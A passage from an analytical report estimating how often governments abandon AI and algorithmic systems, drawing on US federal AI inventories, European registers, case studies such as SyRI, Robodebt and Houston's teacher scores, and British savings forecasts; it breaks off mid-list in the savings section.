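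The rate may also vary from year to year. In 2025 a new administration took office, cut the federal workforce and replaced the previous government's rules on AI. These changes could have ended projects that would otherwise have survived. But Brookings warns that AI now advances so fast that more capable systems may overtake a pilot before it reaches full scale. That would keep the rate high even without a change of government.

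Figures from the Department of Health and Human Services suggest that substantial losses began before 2025. The department's 2024 inventory listed 271 uses, of which 16 were retired, according to *Three Quick Points about the 2024 HHS AI Use Case Inventory*. FedScoop reports that the list had grown by 66 percent, which implies about 163 entries in 2023. If all 16 retired uses were on the 2023 list, they made up about 10 percent of it. However, the 2024 instructions did not require a retired use to have appeared on an earlier list, and these figures cover only one department.

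### What counts as retired

The count of 314 retired uses overstates how many working systems officials gave up, because some never reached deployment. For example, the Department of Veterans Affairs planned a tool called the Machine Algorithm for Report Surveillance to find reports of computer problems that might endanger patients. The department had only "initiated" the tool in 2024 and had retired it by 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA’s latest AI inventory includes new suicide, EHR-focused use cases* (2026). Other retired uses may have been replaced, as Redbox was in Britain.

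A third group may still be in use. For 2025, OMB let agencies report 20 common kinds of AI use collectively, including transcribing meetings, drafting documents and writing code. An agency that had listed its transcription software separately in 2024 no longer had to. If it marked the old entry "retired", the count includes a tool that staff still use, and if it deleted the entry, the tool no longer appears in the individual list.

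Some of the 2,133 uses on the 2024 list had already ended and could not end again. According to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, the "retired" label in 2024 also covered uses that agencies were still winding down, so an agency might list such a use as retired in both years. The two problems push the rate in opposite directions, and neither is likely to change it by more than a percentage point or two.

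### Entries that disappear

Uses that end without the label are a bigger source of error. Brookings matched just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories by agency and name, leaving about 1,100 of the 2,133 uses in the 2024 inventory unmatched. Most of these could be the same projects under new names, but some probably ended.

OMB's rules make it hard to tell which. Agencies may drop a retired use from their inventories after one year, though they can never give its identifier to another use. These identifiers would make it easy to match uses across inventories, but agencies may remove them from the version they publish. The form has a field for the date a use began but none for the date it ended.

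An entry can leave an inventory because a definition changed. Officials at the Department of Energy and NASA told GAO that their totals fell between 2023 and 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research. NASA's total then jumped in 2025, when it started reporting research projects. Counting every missing NASA entry in 2024 as an abandonment would have greatly overstated how many systems the agency abandoned.

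The US Agency for International Development had 137 entries in the 2024 inventory, and the administration closed it in 2025. The State Department took over the agency's remaining work but listed only 60 uses that year, so it can't have adopted most of the 137. Some may be among the 314, or other offices may have kept them. If all 137 ended and none is among the 314, the government stopped 451 uses, or 21 percent.

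The table shows how much each of these uncertainties matters. The 6 percent in the third row is the share of retired uses in the health department's 2024 list. The quarter in the fourth row and the tenth in the fifth are assumptions chosen to show the size of the effect.

| Assumption | Stopped | On the earlier list | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only uses labelled "retired" ended | 314 | 2,133 | 15% |
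| Uses with no stage had retired as often as the rest | 346 | 2,133 | 16% |
| 6 percent of the earlier list had already ended | 314 | 2,005 | 16% |
| A quarter of the retirements were only changes in reporting | 236 | 2,133 | 11% |
| One in ten unmatched uses ended without a label | 427 | 2,133 | 20% |
| All of the closed aid agency's uses ended without a label | 451 | 2,133 | 21% |

The last two rows overlap, since the aid agency's entries would be among the unmatched ones. For all listed projects, a range of 11 to 21 percent a year seems reasonable. The upper half of that range is at least as plausible as the lower, because an agency can easily forget an old entry but has little reason to report a retirement that didn't happen.

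### Veterans Affairs and its 72 retirements

The Department of Veterans Affairs had 11 percent of the entries in 2024 (229 of 2,133) but 23 percent of the retirements (72 of 314). It retired 31 percent of its uses, compared with a little under 13 percent for the rest of the government.

The department retired nearly a third of the uses on its old list, but the number in active use still rose by eight, from the 130 that Nextgov/FCW reported the year before. The full list grew to 367 uses, which MeriTalk breaks down into 138 deployed, 21 in pilots, 136 in pre-deployment and the 72 retired.

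It is unclear how many of the 72 had been in use. In 2024, 99 of the department's entries were at some stage other than full operation, so all 72 could have come from that group. At the other extreme, the department could have switched off 72 working systems and launched 80 new ones. The truth is probably much nearer the first possibility, but the only way to find out is to check each of the old entries.

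The department's inventory also does not specify why it ended the retired systems, which include healthcare, training and operational applications, according to Military Times. A spokesperson told the paper that the department discontinues any use "that cannot be brought into compliance". It is unclear whether this general policy explains any of the 72 retirements.

### Comply or stop by April 2026

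The compliance that the spokesperson mentioned was due by 3 April 2026. By then, agencies had to have safeguards in place for "high-impact" uses, which OMB defines as those whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The safeguards included testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and a way to appeal. OMB told agencies to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't have them by the deadline. The Biden administration had set a similar deadline of 1 December 2024.

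In principle, this could have ended many systems. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about safeguards. A blank field gives some reason to doubt that a safeguard exists, but doesn't prove that it is missing.

An agency also had several ways to keep a system without meeting every requirement. Its chief AI officer could waive a requirement in writing. The agency could also reclassify the use as not high-impact, or move it back to a limited pilot, since those are exempt. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label.

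The Department of Homeland Security used two of these routes in an AI inventory update it published in July, more than three months late. According to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted what it had written about safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a tool for reading licence plates back to the pilot stage, although the department said it had been operational since September 2025.

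The department had also retired four uses since January:

- **Hurricane Score:** ICE gave people whose immigration cases were pending a score from one to five for the risk that they would go into hiding. It had used the tool since February 2019.
- **Résumé screening:** ICE had first deployed this tool in January 2026.
- **FLIR 280 HD:** the Coast Guard used it to detect people in distress in the water. It had been operational since September 2024, though the earlier inventory called it a pilot.
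- **A tool for developing source code:** Customs and Border Protection had not yet deployed it.

The first three were among the department's more than 50 high-impact uses. They may have ended because of the deadline, but the timing is the only evidence for that.

A fifth use, AskTSA, disappeared from the list. It helped airport security staff sort travellers' questions and had been in use since December 2024. FedScoop found no justification for the deletion. The department may have stopped using it, merged it with something else or decided that it didn't need an entry. A count of abandoned systems would therefore omit AskTSA if it included only those labelled "retired", but might wrongly include it if it treated every missing entry as an abandonment.

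In February 2025 the DHS inspector general reported that the department's inventory had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition system, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). The count would miss any of these that ended before the department listed them.

The April deadline came too late to affect the 15 percent figure, which comes from comparing the lists for 2024 and 2025. Its full effect on the number of retirements should appear in the inventory for 2026.

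### Europe's four percent

European figures look much lower. *European Landscape on the Use of Artificial Intelligence by the Public Sector* (Tangi, van Noordt and colleagues, 2022) covers 686 cases from 30 countries up to the end of 2021. Public bodies had fully implemented 38 percent of them, 30 percent were pilots, 25 percent were in development and 3 percent were only planned. The remaining 4 percent, about 27 cases, were no longer in use. These include SyRI, which the report mentions alongside a system that monitored mask-wearing on Paris public transport, although the operator had only put that system on hold.

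The 4 percent is the share of cases that had ever been stopped, so it can't be compared directly with the American annual rate. But Tangi and colleagues also give the number of cases that began in each year, from one in 2010 to 167 in 2021, which allows a rough conversion to an annual rate. If the cases began in the middle of the year on average, the 686 had existed for about 1,660 years in total by the end of 2021. Twenty-seven endings in 1,660 years is 1.6 percent a year. At the American rate of 15 percent a year, about 205 of the cases, or 30 percent, would have ended.

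The 4 percent is best read as the share of European government projects whose end somebody noticed, so the real difference in abandonment rates is probably less than ninefold. News articles were the main source of cases, and they usually describe a project at its launch. Tangi and colleagues rechecked the earliest cases after several months, but they warn that a case from 2019 may have changed since without any public sign of it. They also write that a significant number of uses seem to "disappear" after a short pilot.

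The Joint Research Centre's *Selected AI cases in the public sector* (2021), the dataset behind the study, is no longer updated and, by its own description, is not a complete inventory. Its successor, Public Sector Tech Watch, had 1,295 AI cases by June 2024, according to Brizuela, Montino and colleagues in *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies within the European public sector* (2024). They advise governments to check early whether a project is feasible, so that fewer pilots are discontinued.

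By March 2026 the number of AI cases had grown to 1,805 (Arias Sierra, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence in European Public Administration*). The data have columns for a project's status and end year, but some of the end years must be planned dates, such as the end of a grant, because they run as late as 2030. Counting every case with an end year as abandoned would therefore include projects that are still running. A safer method would be to take all the cases in use in one edition and check their status in an edition from a year later.

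### The Dutch, British and Canadian registers

The Dutch Algorithm Register explains individual endings better than the American inventory does. Rotterdam's entry for its welfare model gives an end date and the reason, and Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check gives an end date. An annual rate of abandonment is harder to get from the register. The share of entries marked as ended includes systems that stopped in different years, and the end dates are not always reliable. Rotterdam's model, for example, has two recorded end dates, in different years, so its ending could be counted in either.

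The British register covers systems from the pilot stage onward, so in theory it should come closest to giving an abandonment rate for deployed systems. But there is no duty to report when a system's use ends, so a low count could just mean that nobody updated the records. The count would also be little guide to what happens in councils and police forces, which don't have to take part.

Canada's federal AI register dates only from November 2025, so it has little history to compare. It could soon become useful if the government keeps every old edition online and gives each system a permanent identifier.

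### A range for deployed systems

The federal data don't show how many of the 314 retired uses had been deployed, but they allow an estimate. In 2024, 104 of the health department's 271 uses were in operation, as were 130 of the 229 at Veterans Affairs. Together that is 47 percent. Suppose the same was true of the whole government, and that agencies stopped other projects *k* times as often as deployed systems. If *x* is the annual rate for deployed systems, then

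0.47*x* + 0.53*kx* = 14.7%

If deployed systems ended as often as the rest (*k* = 1), *x* is 14.7 percent. It is 9.6 percent if they ended half as often, and 5.7 percent if they ended a quarter as often. They are unlikely to have ended more often than the rest, because an agency has usually tested a deployed system, paid for it and trained people to use it, while a project in development may be little more than a proposal.

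Homeland Security's update offers a weak check. Four uses that had been in operation, including AskTSA, left its list in about six months. If 32 percent of its 238 listed uses were deployed, as in the government as a whole, then about 75 were in operation, and losing four in six months is a rate of roughly 10 percent a year. But the numbers are small, a compliance deadline fell in the middle of the period, and AskTSA may not have ended.

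A reasonable estimate is therefore that federal agencies stop using 5 to 15 percent of their deployed systems each year, with 10 percent as a middle guess. At 10 percent, 59 of 100 systems would still be in use after five years, compared with 77 at 5 percent and 44 at 15 percent. These figures include replacements, so the share of tasks that go back to people or to simpler methods must be smaller.

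The range is a judgement based almost entirely on one government in one unusual year. It may not fit police forces or town councils, where a single supplier can end dozens of uses at once. The quickest way to narrow it would be to check what stage the 2024 inventory listed for each of the 314 retired uses. OMB's published files should allow this for every entry whose name or identifier has not changed.

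### How many endings are quiet

Most federal retirements are probably quiet abandonments, because agencies label systems as retired without giving a reason and can do so long after the systems stop running. Agencies didn't have to publish their 2025 inventories until 28 January 2026, partly because of a government shutdown, so a system that stopped early in 2025 could have been out of use for nearly a year before its entry changed.

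Some agencies may have explained an ending elsewhere, in a press release or a hearing. But for the share that ended quietly to fall below 80 percent, agencies would have had to announce and explain more than 60 of the 314 endings at about the time they happened. That seems unlikely, so 80 percent is probably a cautious estimate. Many of these endings are minor, such as that of an unfinished coding tool, and few people would want a press release about them.

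Governments ought to explain why they retire systems that affect people's rights, and sometimes they do. The Home Office explained why it dropped its visa tool, and Illinois explained why it dropped its child-welfare scores, but both systems were already under public attack. ICE used the Hurricane Score to score people for seven years. The updated inventory lists it as retired, and Homeland Security did not respond to FedScoop's request for comment before publication.

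## Why public algorithms are abandoned: the causes compared

Registers seldom record why a system ended, so information about the causes has to come from individual cases and the few researchers who have collected them. The table compares 16 of the better-documented cases.

| System | In use | Who ended it | Reason given | Documented problem | End announced? | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
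| SyRI, Netherlands | 2014–2020 | Court | Breach of the right to private life | No outside check possible | Yes | New law on data sharing |
| Welfare model, Rotterdam | 2017–2021 | City | Bias it could not remove | Bias, small gain over random checks | Explained later | No direct replacement |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Pilot, to 2023 | City | Bias in the pilot | Bias | Unclear | Staff choose cases |
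| Parental benefit model, Sweden | 2013–2025 | Agency | Review under new EU rules | Alleged discrimination | Apparently not | No plans to bring it back |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015–2019 | Government | Conceded the legal point | Unlawful debts | Yes | Refunds, two settlements |
| MiDAS fraud findings, Michigan | 2013–2015 | Agency | None known | Mostly false findings | Unclear | Staff check accusations |
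| Benefit checks, Bristol | 2014–2020 | Council | Little time saved, little fraud found | The same | Yes | Direct checks against records |
| HART, Durham | 2016–2020 or 2021 | Police | Cost of upkeep | Barely better than officers | No | Unknown |
| LASER scores, Los Angeles | 2011–2018 | Police | Inconsistent data | Inconsistent selection | Months later | Reworked patrol strategies |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | About 2011–2020 | Police | Budget | No proof that it cut crime | Yes | Other data-based patrols |
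| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | 2012–2019 | Police | None announced | Outdated scores, no protective effect | No | No successor known |
| Child risk scores, Illinois | 2015–2017 | New director | Poor predictions | Misleading scores, missed deaths | Yes | Work on case records |
| Hotline screening tool, Oregon | 2018–2022 | Agency | Disparities, new process | No outcome study known | To staff first | Written criteria |
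| MyCity chatbot, New York | 2023–2026 | New mayor | Unusable, costly | Unlawful advice, missing answers | Yes | City website |
| Redbox, Britain | 2024–2025 | Department | Commercial products | None known | Explained, timing unclear | Commercial assistants |
| Aigent and A-cubed, Britain | Prototypes, to early 2025 | Department | None announced | Hard to scale and test | No | Other AI trials |

Only SyRI ended because a court ruled against it, and by then no public body was running a SyRI project. In every other case, the body that used the system or the politician in charge decided to stop, although the Australian government did so only when it was about to lose in court. Fewer than half of the endings were announced clearly and promptly. The share is probably lower among ordinary systems, which attract less attention.

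Several of the official reasons concern circumstances rather than the tool. Los Angeles cited its budget, Durham cited the cost of upkeep, and the Swedish agency cited a new European regulation. All three may be true, but such reasons can also hide a fault in the tool, so a count of faulty tools based on official statements will miss some.

### What three studies found

Redden and colleagues recorded every factor they could find behind their 61 paused and cancelled systems. Doubts within government about whether the system worked appeared in 31 cases, criticism or protest from civil society in 26, critical media investigation in 24 and legal action in 19. Officials' concerns about privacy or fairness appeared in 13, critical reviews by official bodies in 12, political intervention in eight, problems with procurement or ownership in six and a company's decision to withdraw its product in three.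 With five factors marked "other", the total is 147, or about 2.4 per case, so these counts don't show that half of the systems ended because they didn't work.

The 19 cases counted as legal action include nine in which a city council passed a ban, mostly on facial recognition, and ten legal challenges, eight of which had succeeded. Redden and colleagues worked mainly from documents, and they warn that it is hard to tell how much press coverage influenced a decision, especially an old one.

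Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in government and business, 24 of which led to abandonment. They focused more on the order of events than on counting causes. In most of the 24 cases, the owner chose to abandon the algorithm, and owners who explained their decision publicly often cited harm. The researchers relied on public accounts, which can be misleading. For instance, they describe SyRI as having falsely predicted benefit fraud by thousands of people, which sounds more like the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than anything the court found about SyRI.

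Chappidi and Singh got very different results from their two sources. They found 91 abandoned systems in a crowdsourced database of AI incidents, 85 percent of which had already been in use. They also surveyed people who work on AI, and 28 suitable respondents described 12 abandoned systems. The respondents named five more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but hadn't. Chappidi and Singh include these five in their totals, but the table below leaves them out. Where the paper has two counts for the same factor, the table gives both.

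| Factor | Incident database (91 systems) | Survey (12 systems) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from those affected and other outsiders | 45 or 48 | 6 |
| Legal concerns | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Problems in development, including poor performance | 23 or 26 | 11 |
| Limited money, time or expertise | 4 | 6 |
| Organisational problems, such as changed priorities | 3 or 10 | 8 |

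### How the samples produce the disagreement

Ethical concerns appear in 89 percent of the database cases and 25 percent of the survey cases. Most of this gap probably comes from how the cases were collected. People add an algorithm to an incident database when it has caused a controversy. If a council lets a contract lapse because the only employee who understood the software has left, there is no incident to record and little for journalists to report.

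If some cases are much more likely to be recorded than others, a minority cause can look almost universal. Suppose organisations abandon 1,000 AI systems, 200 of them amid ethical concerns and 800 without any. If contributors to the database record 81 of the 200 but only 10 of the 800, 89 percent of the 91 entries will involve ethical concerns. Chappidi and Singh found the same share, even though the true share in this example is 20 percent.

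Chappidi and Singh expected the pattern, and they point out that outsiders rarely see an organisation's budget or internal disputes. The figure of four in 91 therefore counts only the cases in which somebody published evidence of a resource problem, and it is nearly useless for estimating how often such problems end a system.

The survey is also weak because it covers only 12 cases and its respondents came from professional networks. They ticked factors on a list, which makes it easy to name several, and developers may notice a technical problem sooner than harm to people they never meet. Few of the 12 cases were clearly government systems. The 12 included a chatbot for public assistance applications, but also tools for software engineers and a search for fraudulent cryptocurrency users.

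The two sets of cases also come from different stages of a system's life. Respondents reported that only one of the 12 abandoned projects ended at the deployment stage and that most of the others ended well before it. A project that stops during data collection has had little chance to harm anybody, so ethical concerns could be rarer in the survey even if both samples were perfectly representative. The results are compatible if scandals end a fair number of working systems while technical problems end most unfinished ones.

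Redden and colleagues also drew their cases largely from public material, and their cases resemble the database more than the survey. That material included government reviews, which may be why they found doubts about effectiveness so often.

### Six phases of a campaign

Johnson and colleagues divide the events that lead to an abandonment into six phases:

1. Discovery: outsiders learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Pittsburgh tried out a predictive policing tool for more than a year before the public heard of it.
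2. Diagnosis: critics test the algorithm's output or investigate how officials designed and adopted it. In Missouri, nurses filled in assessments for 1,200 patients so that legal aid groups and researchers could estimate the effect of a proposed home-care algorithm.
3. Dissemination: critics take their findings to the press, to politicians or onto the street.
4. Dialogue: the owner responds, whether in court, in public or in private, and may deny the harm or accept it.
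5. Decision: the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, unless a court or legislature forces it to stop.
6. Death: the owner moves to another method, and people whom the algorithm harmed may seek redress.

The phases can overlap or repeat, and some cases skip a few. They describe well how a campaign succeeds, but they don't apply when an algorithm is abandoned without one. Redbox faced little or no public opposition, and nobody outside Durham seems to have forced the end of HART.

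Johnson and colleagues also compared algorithms that were abandoned quickly with those abandoned slowly, and identified seven factors that affect the outcome. Consumer products were abandoned faster than algorithms that organisations use on other people, because customers at least know that the product exists. Early public notice, access for independent testers and widely seen criticism also helped end algorithms sooner. Critics did better when the owner had stated the algorithm's purpose, which gave them something to argue against. A new law banning a type of algorithm worked faster than a lawsuit under an older law.

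The remaining factor is how much else depends on the algorithm. A chatbot can usually be switched off without much disruption, but Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. When a state court ended its use, officials had to scramble for another way to make those decisions, such as training people to assess patients.

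Most of these factors make governments less likely to abandon a system quickly, because government systems tend to score people who don't know they are being scored and to feed into other official procedures. But the researchers saw these patterns in 40 well-documented cases and did not test them statistically, and the MyCity chatbot is a counterexample. It was public, easy to test and widely criticised, and hardly anything depended on it, yet it stayed in use for almost two years after the first exposé.

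Court cases in the collection took years. Lawyers for Medicaid patients in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts before settling. Selection may explain part of the delay, because critics tend to sue owners who have already refused to stop.

After an algorithm is abandoned, its earlier decisions usually stand. Johnson and colleagues found only a few owners who reversed them all, such as the British exam boards that replaced every grade set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of others with similar cuts to their care got nothing. The refunds for Robodebt and MiDAS are therefore unusual. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, adds that staff may keep using a system's categories and thresholds as informal "best practices" after it is removed.

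### Fault, exposure and decision

Much of the confusion about causes comes from listing faults, exposures and decisions together. A *fault* is something wrong with the system. An *exposure* is an event that brings the fault to the attention of the public or of someone who could act on it. A *decision* ends the system's use, and it may have causes other than the fault and its exposure.

Redden and colleagues' categories include faults, such as doubtful effectiveness; exposures, such as a newspaper investigation; and decisions, such as a company's withdrawal of its product. If a reporter reveals that a tool is inaccurate and the company then withdraws it, the case is counted in all three of these categories. It then makes little sense to ask whether media coverage or inaccuracy is the bigger cause, because the coverage was about the inaccuracy.

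The distinction also reconciles two of the studies. Redden and colleagues attribute 18 of their 31 endings after deployment to a government review or a legal challenge, while Johnson and colleagues found that most owners stopped by choice. A review usually exposes a fault and leaves the decision to the owner. For example, the Los Angeles police ended LASER after a critical review by the inspector general, so that ending can count as both the result of a review and the owner's choice.

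Five cases show how much the three can differ. The last column is partly inference, since officials seldom describe how they reached a decision.

| System | Fault | Exposure | Likely trigger of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts based on averaged income | Press reports, December 2016 | Prospect of defeat in court, late 2019 |
| Strategic Subject List | No protective effect | RAND study, 2016 | End of a federal grant, September 2019 |
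| MyCity chatbot | Wrong and missing answers | Journalists' tests, March 2024 | New mayor with a budget gap, January 2026 |
| Smart Check | Bias | The city's own pilot, 2023 | Results of the pilot |
| Oregon screening tool | Possible racial disparities | Press report on a similar tool, April 2022 | Move to a new process, under way by November 2021 |

In the first three cases, the public could have known about the fault about two to three years before the system ended. The systems ended when the legal risk, the funding or the person in charge changed. Exposure wasn't enough to end them quickly, but it may still have been necessary, because a new mayor has no reason to close a chatbot that everybody believes is working.

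Oregon was already preparing a replacement for its tool when the Associated Press story ran. Johnson and colleagues use the case as an example of the power of the press, because the state announced the end of the tool within weeks of the story. But the timing alone doesn't show that the story caused the decision.

In Amsterdam, the fault arose, was exposed and led the city to abandon the tool, all within one pilot. The city did not yet depend on the tool, which made it much easier to act on a bad result.

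### Testing the rival explanations

The simplest explanation is that the tools didn't work. It has the most support in Redden and colleagues' count, and few of the 16 systems in the first table had good evidence of a benefit. It fits some cases well, such as AURA, a child-abuse risk score that Los Angeles County tested on past reports in 2014. The county found a false positive rate of 95 percent and dropped the tool. The official who reviewed it feared that so many false alarms would overwhelm the child protection system. He also objected that the supplier's model was a "black box", so nobody could see how each input affected a score.

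"Didn't work" can mean several things. MyCity gave plainly wrong answers, while PredPol and HART predicted somewhat better than people did, but without a proven benefit. In many cases nobody had measured the benefit properly. Poor performance also does not easily explain when the tools were abandoned, since a tool that never worked could have ended in any year, and several of these ran for most of a decade.

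Some tools did roughly what their owners wanted but were abandoned because people found the results unfair or a court found them unlawful. In Boston, an MIT team designed an algorithm to make school bus routes more efficient and then used it to spread school start times more fairly. Parents protested that the new times would disrupt their work and family lives, and the mayor cancelled the plan. Nothing in Redden and colleagues' account suggests that the algorithm failed at its task. Rotterdam's welfare model is a less clear example. According to the city's own figures, it did better than random selection, but the city could not remove its bias.

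Few cases are as clear-cut as Boston's, because unlawful systems often worked badly too. Between December 2012 and January 2015, Michigan used a matching program to stop food assistance for people with outstanding warrants for serious crimes. The program wrongly matched more than 19,000 residents. The courts ended the practice because the state had disqualified people based on a computer match without reviewing each case. Having an official review each case might have caught many of the errors.

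Houston's school district scored its teachers with software from the company SAS, which kept the calculation secret. Teachers who might lose their jobs over a score couldn't check it, and a judge sided with them on due process grounds. The district ended the contract in 2016. Secrecy made the scores legally vulnerable and kept outsiders from finding out whether they were any good, as it did with SyRI.

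A third explanation is that the organisation couldn't keep the tool going. Courts in Spokane, Washington, began using a risk assessment called SAFER in 2017 to help decide whom to release before trial. Staff left, the software had glitches, and connecting it to the state's court data was difficult. After nearly three years, officials switched to an off-the-shelf tool that needed less information. Chappidi and Singh report that an algorithm for assigning teachers to schools in Italy was so badly built that nobody could evaluate it, which they attribute to a lack of technical expertise.

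Federal agencies in the United States face similar problems. Brookings reports that they start planning budgets a year and a half before the financial year begins, and AI can change a lot in that time. At least a quarter of the government's job advertisements for AI skills since 2016 appeared in 2024 or later. Many of the people hired through these recent advertisements may still have been on probation, and so easier to dismiss, when the workforce cuts began in early 2025. Brookings doesn't know how many left, and nobody has linked the retirement of particular systems in the inventory to staff departures.

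This third explanation is probably the most undercounted, for the same reasons that incident databases are a poor guide. It is also hard to separate from the first. An office that values a tool will usually look for the money or staff to keep it, so an office that says it couldn't afford a tool often means that the tool wasn't worth the price. Durham's explanation for abandoning HART can be read either way.

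When governments abandon systems already in use, the evidence points to a combination of causes more than to any single one. A tool whose benefit is weak or unproven can survive for years, but it has few defenders when a grant runs out, a court case goes badly or a new leader arrives. Allegheny County's screening tool, which had published evaluations and a supporter at the top of the department, survived similar criticism. For projects that stop before use, technical trouble and a lack of resources are more likely causes, though the best evidence for this is a survey of 12 cases.

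### Why failing systems keep running

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes how those who build or buy AI have an incentive to measure something cheap and convenient instead of what matters, because much of the harm from the system's errors falls on the people it judges. Officials who choose a system rarely suffer from its mistakes, so they also have less reason to stop using it. Robodebt's false debts, for example, looked like savings to the government until it faced court cases and had to pay refunds.

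Contracts make it harder for governments to abandon an algorithm. In 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year deal with IBM and a call-centre company to automate decisions on food stamps, Medicaid and other benefits. Redden and colleagues report long waits, lost documents and wrongful refusals. The governor cancelled the $1.3 billion contract in October 2009, and the state and IBM then fought a long lawsuit, which the state eventually won.

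Smaller contracts also cause problems. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. The cities generally had to sign a contract before they could try a supplier's system, and they often didn't renegotiate it afterwards. After harms came to light, three employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its supplier found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

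Suppliers also controlled much of the evidence about their systems. Some refused to tell cities how accurate the systems were for different demographic groups, and many provided no evaluation after deployment. One city had to invent its own measures to find out whether its gunshot detection system was still effective. Some city employees thought testing was the supplier's job. If the supplier disagrees, nobody tests the system, and the city has no results that would justify ending its use.

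Even an employee who sees a problem may lack the power to act. In some cities, the staff who reviewed AI could raise objections but not block a purchase, and Johnson, Silva and colleagues found that many purchases went ahead even though the supplier hadn't met the city's standards. Cities often didn't review free or cheap tools at all. These tools should be easy to drop, but a city that never knew it had one won't record when people stop using it. The researchers' interviews cover mostly large cities and leave out the suppliers' side.

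Federal agencies also commonly depend on suppliers. According to Brookings, contractors helped build 72 percent of deployed uses whose origin is known, compared with about half of those not yet deployed. Agencies may be doing more of the newer work themselves, or they may find it hard to get their own prototypes into use, so that systems built with contractors are more likely to be deployed.

Whether an agency uses an algorithm can depend heavily on who inside it objects. Kawakami et al. (2024) interviewed 16 people at three American public agencies, most of whom favoured using more AI. One manager recalled a risk score for reports of child maltreatment that never went into use because a director opposed it. The director belonged to a minority, had been a teenage parent and had once been called in by child services. The director doubted that the algorithm would have helped, but the manager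 thought it would have rated the director's family as very low risk.

Frontline workers had much less influence. Managers and developers tended to attribute their objections to a poor understanding of AI or a fear of losing their jobs. The workers' concerns were more practical, such as the effort of entering data consistently enough for a model to use. One worker said that colleagues in a pilot had run the tool without really judging its results, perhaps because they were short of time or didn't want to offend the developers. An agency can learn very little from such a pilot about whether the tool works, even if nobody complains.

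Few respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey knew of a formal process for deciding whether a project should go ahead. One had warned a client that a tool for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client wanted a solution that used AI, and the project continued.

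## What the abandonment rate means for forecasts of AI's benefits in government

Governments often start AI projects because of forecasts of large savings. The best-known forecasts are British, and they mostly estimate what AI could save if public bodies used it wherever it would help and kept using it. But US federal agencies stop about 15 percent of their listed projects in a year. A rate like that lowers the expected benefit considerably, but it probably matters less than how much of the promised benefit a tool delivers while running, which governments rarely measure.

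### The £45 billion estimate

In January 2025 the British government announced that better technology could save the public sector £45 billion a year. In a press release, it compared this with the cost of running every primary school in the country for a year. Its *State of digital government review* estimated the savings at 4 to 7 percent of public spending, on the condition of "full potential digitisation".

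The estimate consists of £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). These add up to £46 billion rather than £45 billion, presumably because of rounding. According to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*, officials reached the £36 billion by analysing central government, the health service and the police, then applying the results to the whole public sector. It is the low end of a range that goes up to £72 billion. That range probably also explains the "4 to 7 percent". If £45 billion is 4 percent of spending, 7 percent is about £79 billion, which is close to the total at the high end.

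Scaling up in this way is risky because the savings depend on which tasks people do. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports internal estimates that executive officers, a junior management grade, spend 48 percent of their time on routine tasks and senior civil servants spend none. A school or a fire station has a very different mix of jobs from a ministry. Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told a parliamentary committee that the method was "perfectly good" but also "a guess". She expected some easy gains, then many projects that might each take a year and a half to save 1 percent.

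The £45 billion has no date attached, and it is a gross figure because the government was still working out the cost of the necessary investment. When ministers explained the figure to Parliament, they didn't mention an allowance for tools that departments build and then drop. Choosing the low end of the range leaves some room for failures, but there is no way to tell whether it is enough.

The government has since become more careful about the £45 billion figure. In Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2026), a minister calls it "an estimate of opportunity, rather than a forecast or committed saving". The Treasury didn't include it in the 2025 Spending Review, which instead requires departments to find savings of at least 5 percent by 2028–29, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). As an estimate of opportunity, the figure is compatible with any abandonment rate, but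 it becomes misleading when used in a budget.

A later study, *Beyond Automation* (Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2025), has a better-documented method and gives much smaller numbers, though only for the civil service. The researchers, mostly from the Government Digital Service, used a language model to extract 1.5 million tasks from 193,497 civil service job advertisements and score how far AI could do each one. They treated about 18 percent of the jobs as fully automatable. For most of the rest, they used a model to redesign the job around the work that people still do better. They estimate potential cost reductions of £1.1 billion and productivity gains of £5.2 billion. Only about a sixth of the total would come from lower costs, and the rest depends on staff doing something valuable with the time they save. The calculation assumes that AI takes over every task that scores high enough,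 so it doesn't account for tools that offices try and then abandon.

### The Tony Blair Institute's estimates

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former prime minister, published two estimates in 2024. The more detailed one, in the Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024), works roughly like this:

1. AI could partly automate more than 40 percent of public sector tasks, which would save a fifth of all staff time.
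2. Some professions, such as nursing and science teaching, are so short of staff that the time saved would replace unpaid overtime instead of jobs. Leaving them out reduces the saving to a sixth.
3. The public sector wage bill is £240 billion a year. A sixth of that is £40 billion, and the institute's exact figure is £41 billion.
4. Running the technology would cost about £4 billion a year, so the net saving is £37 billion.

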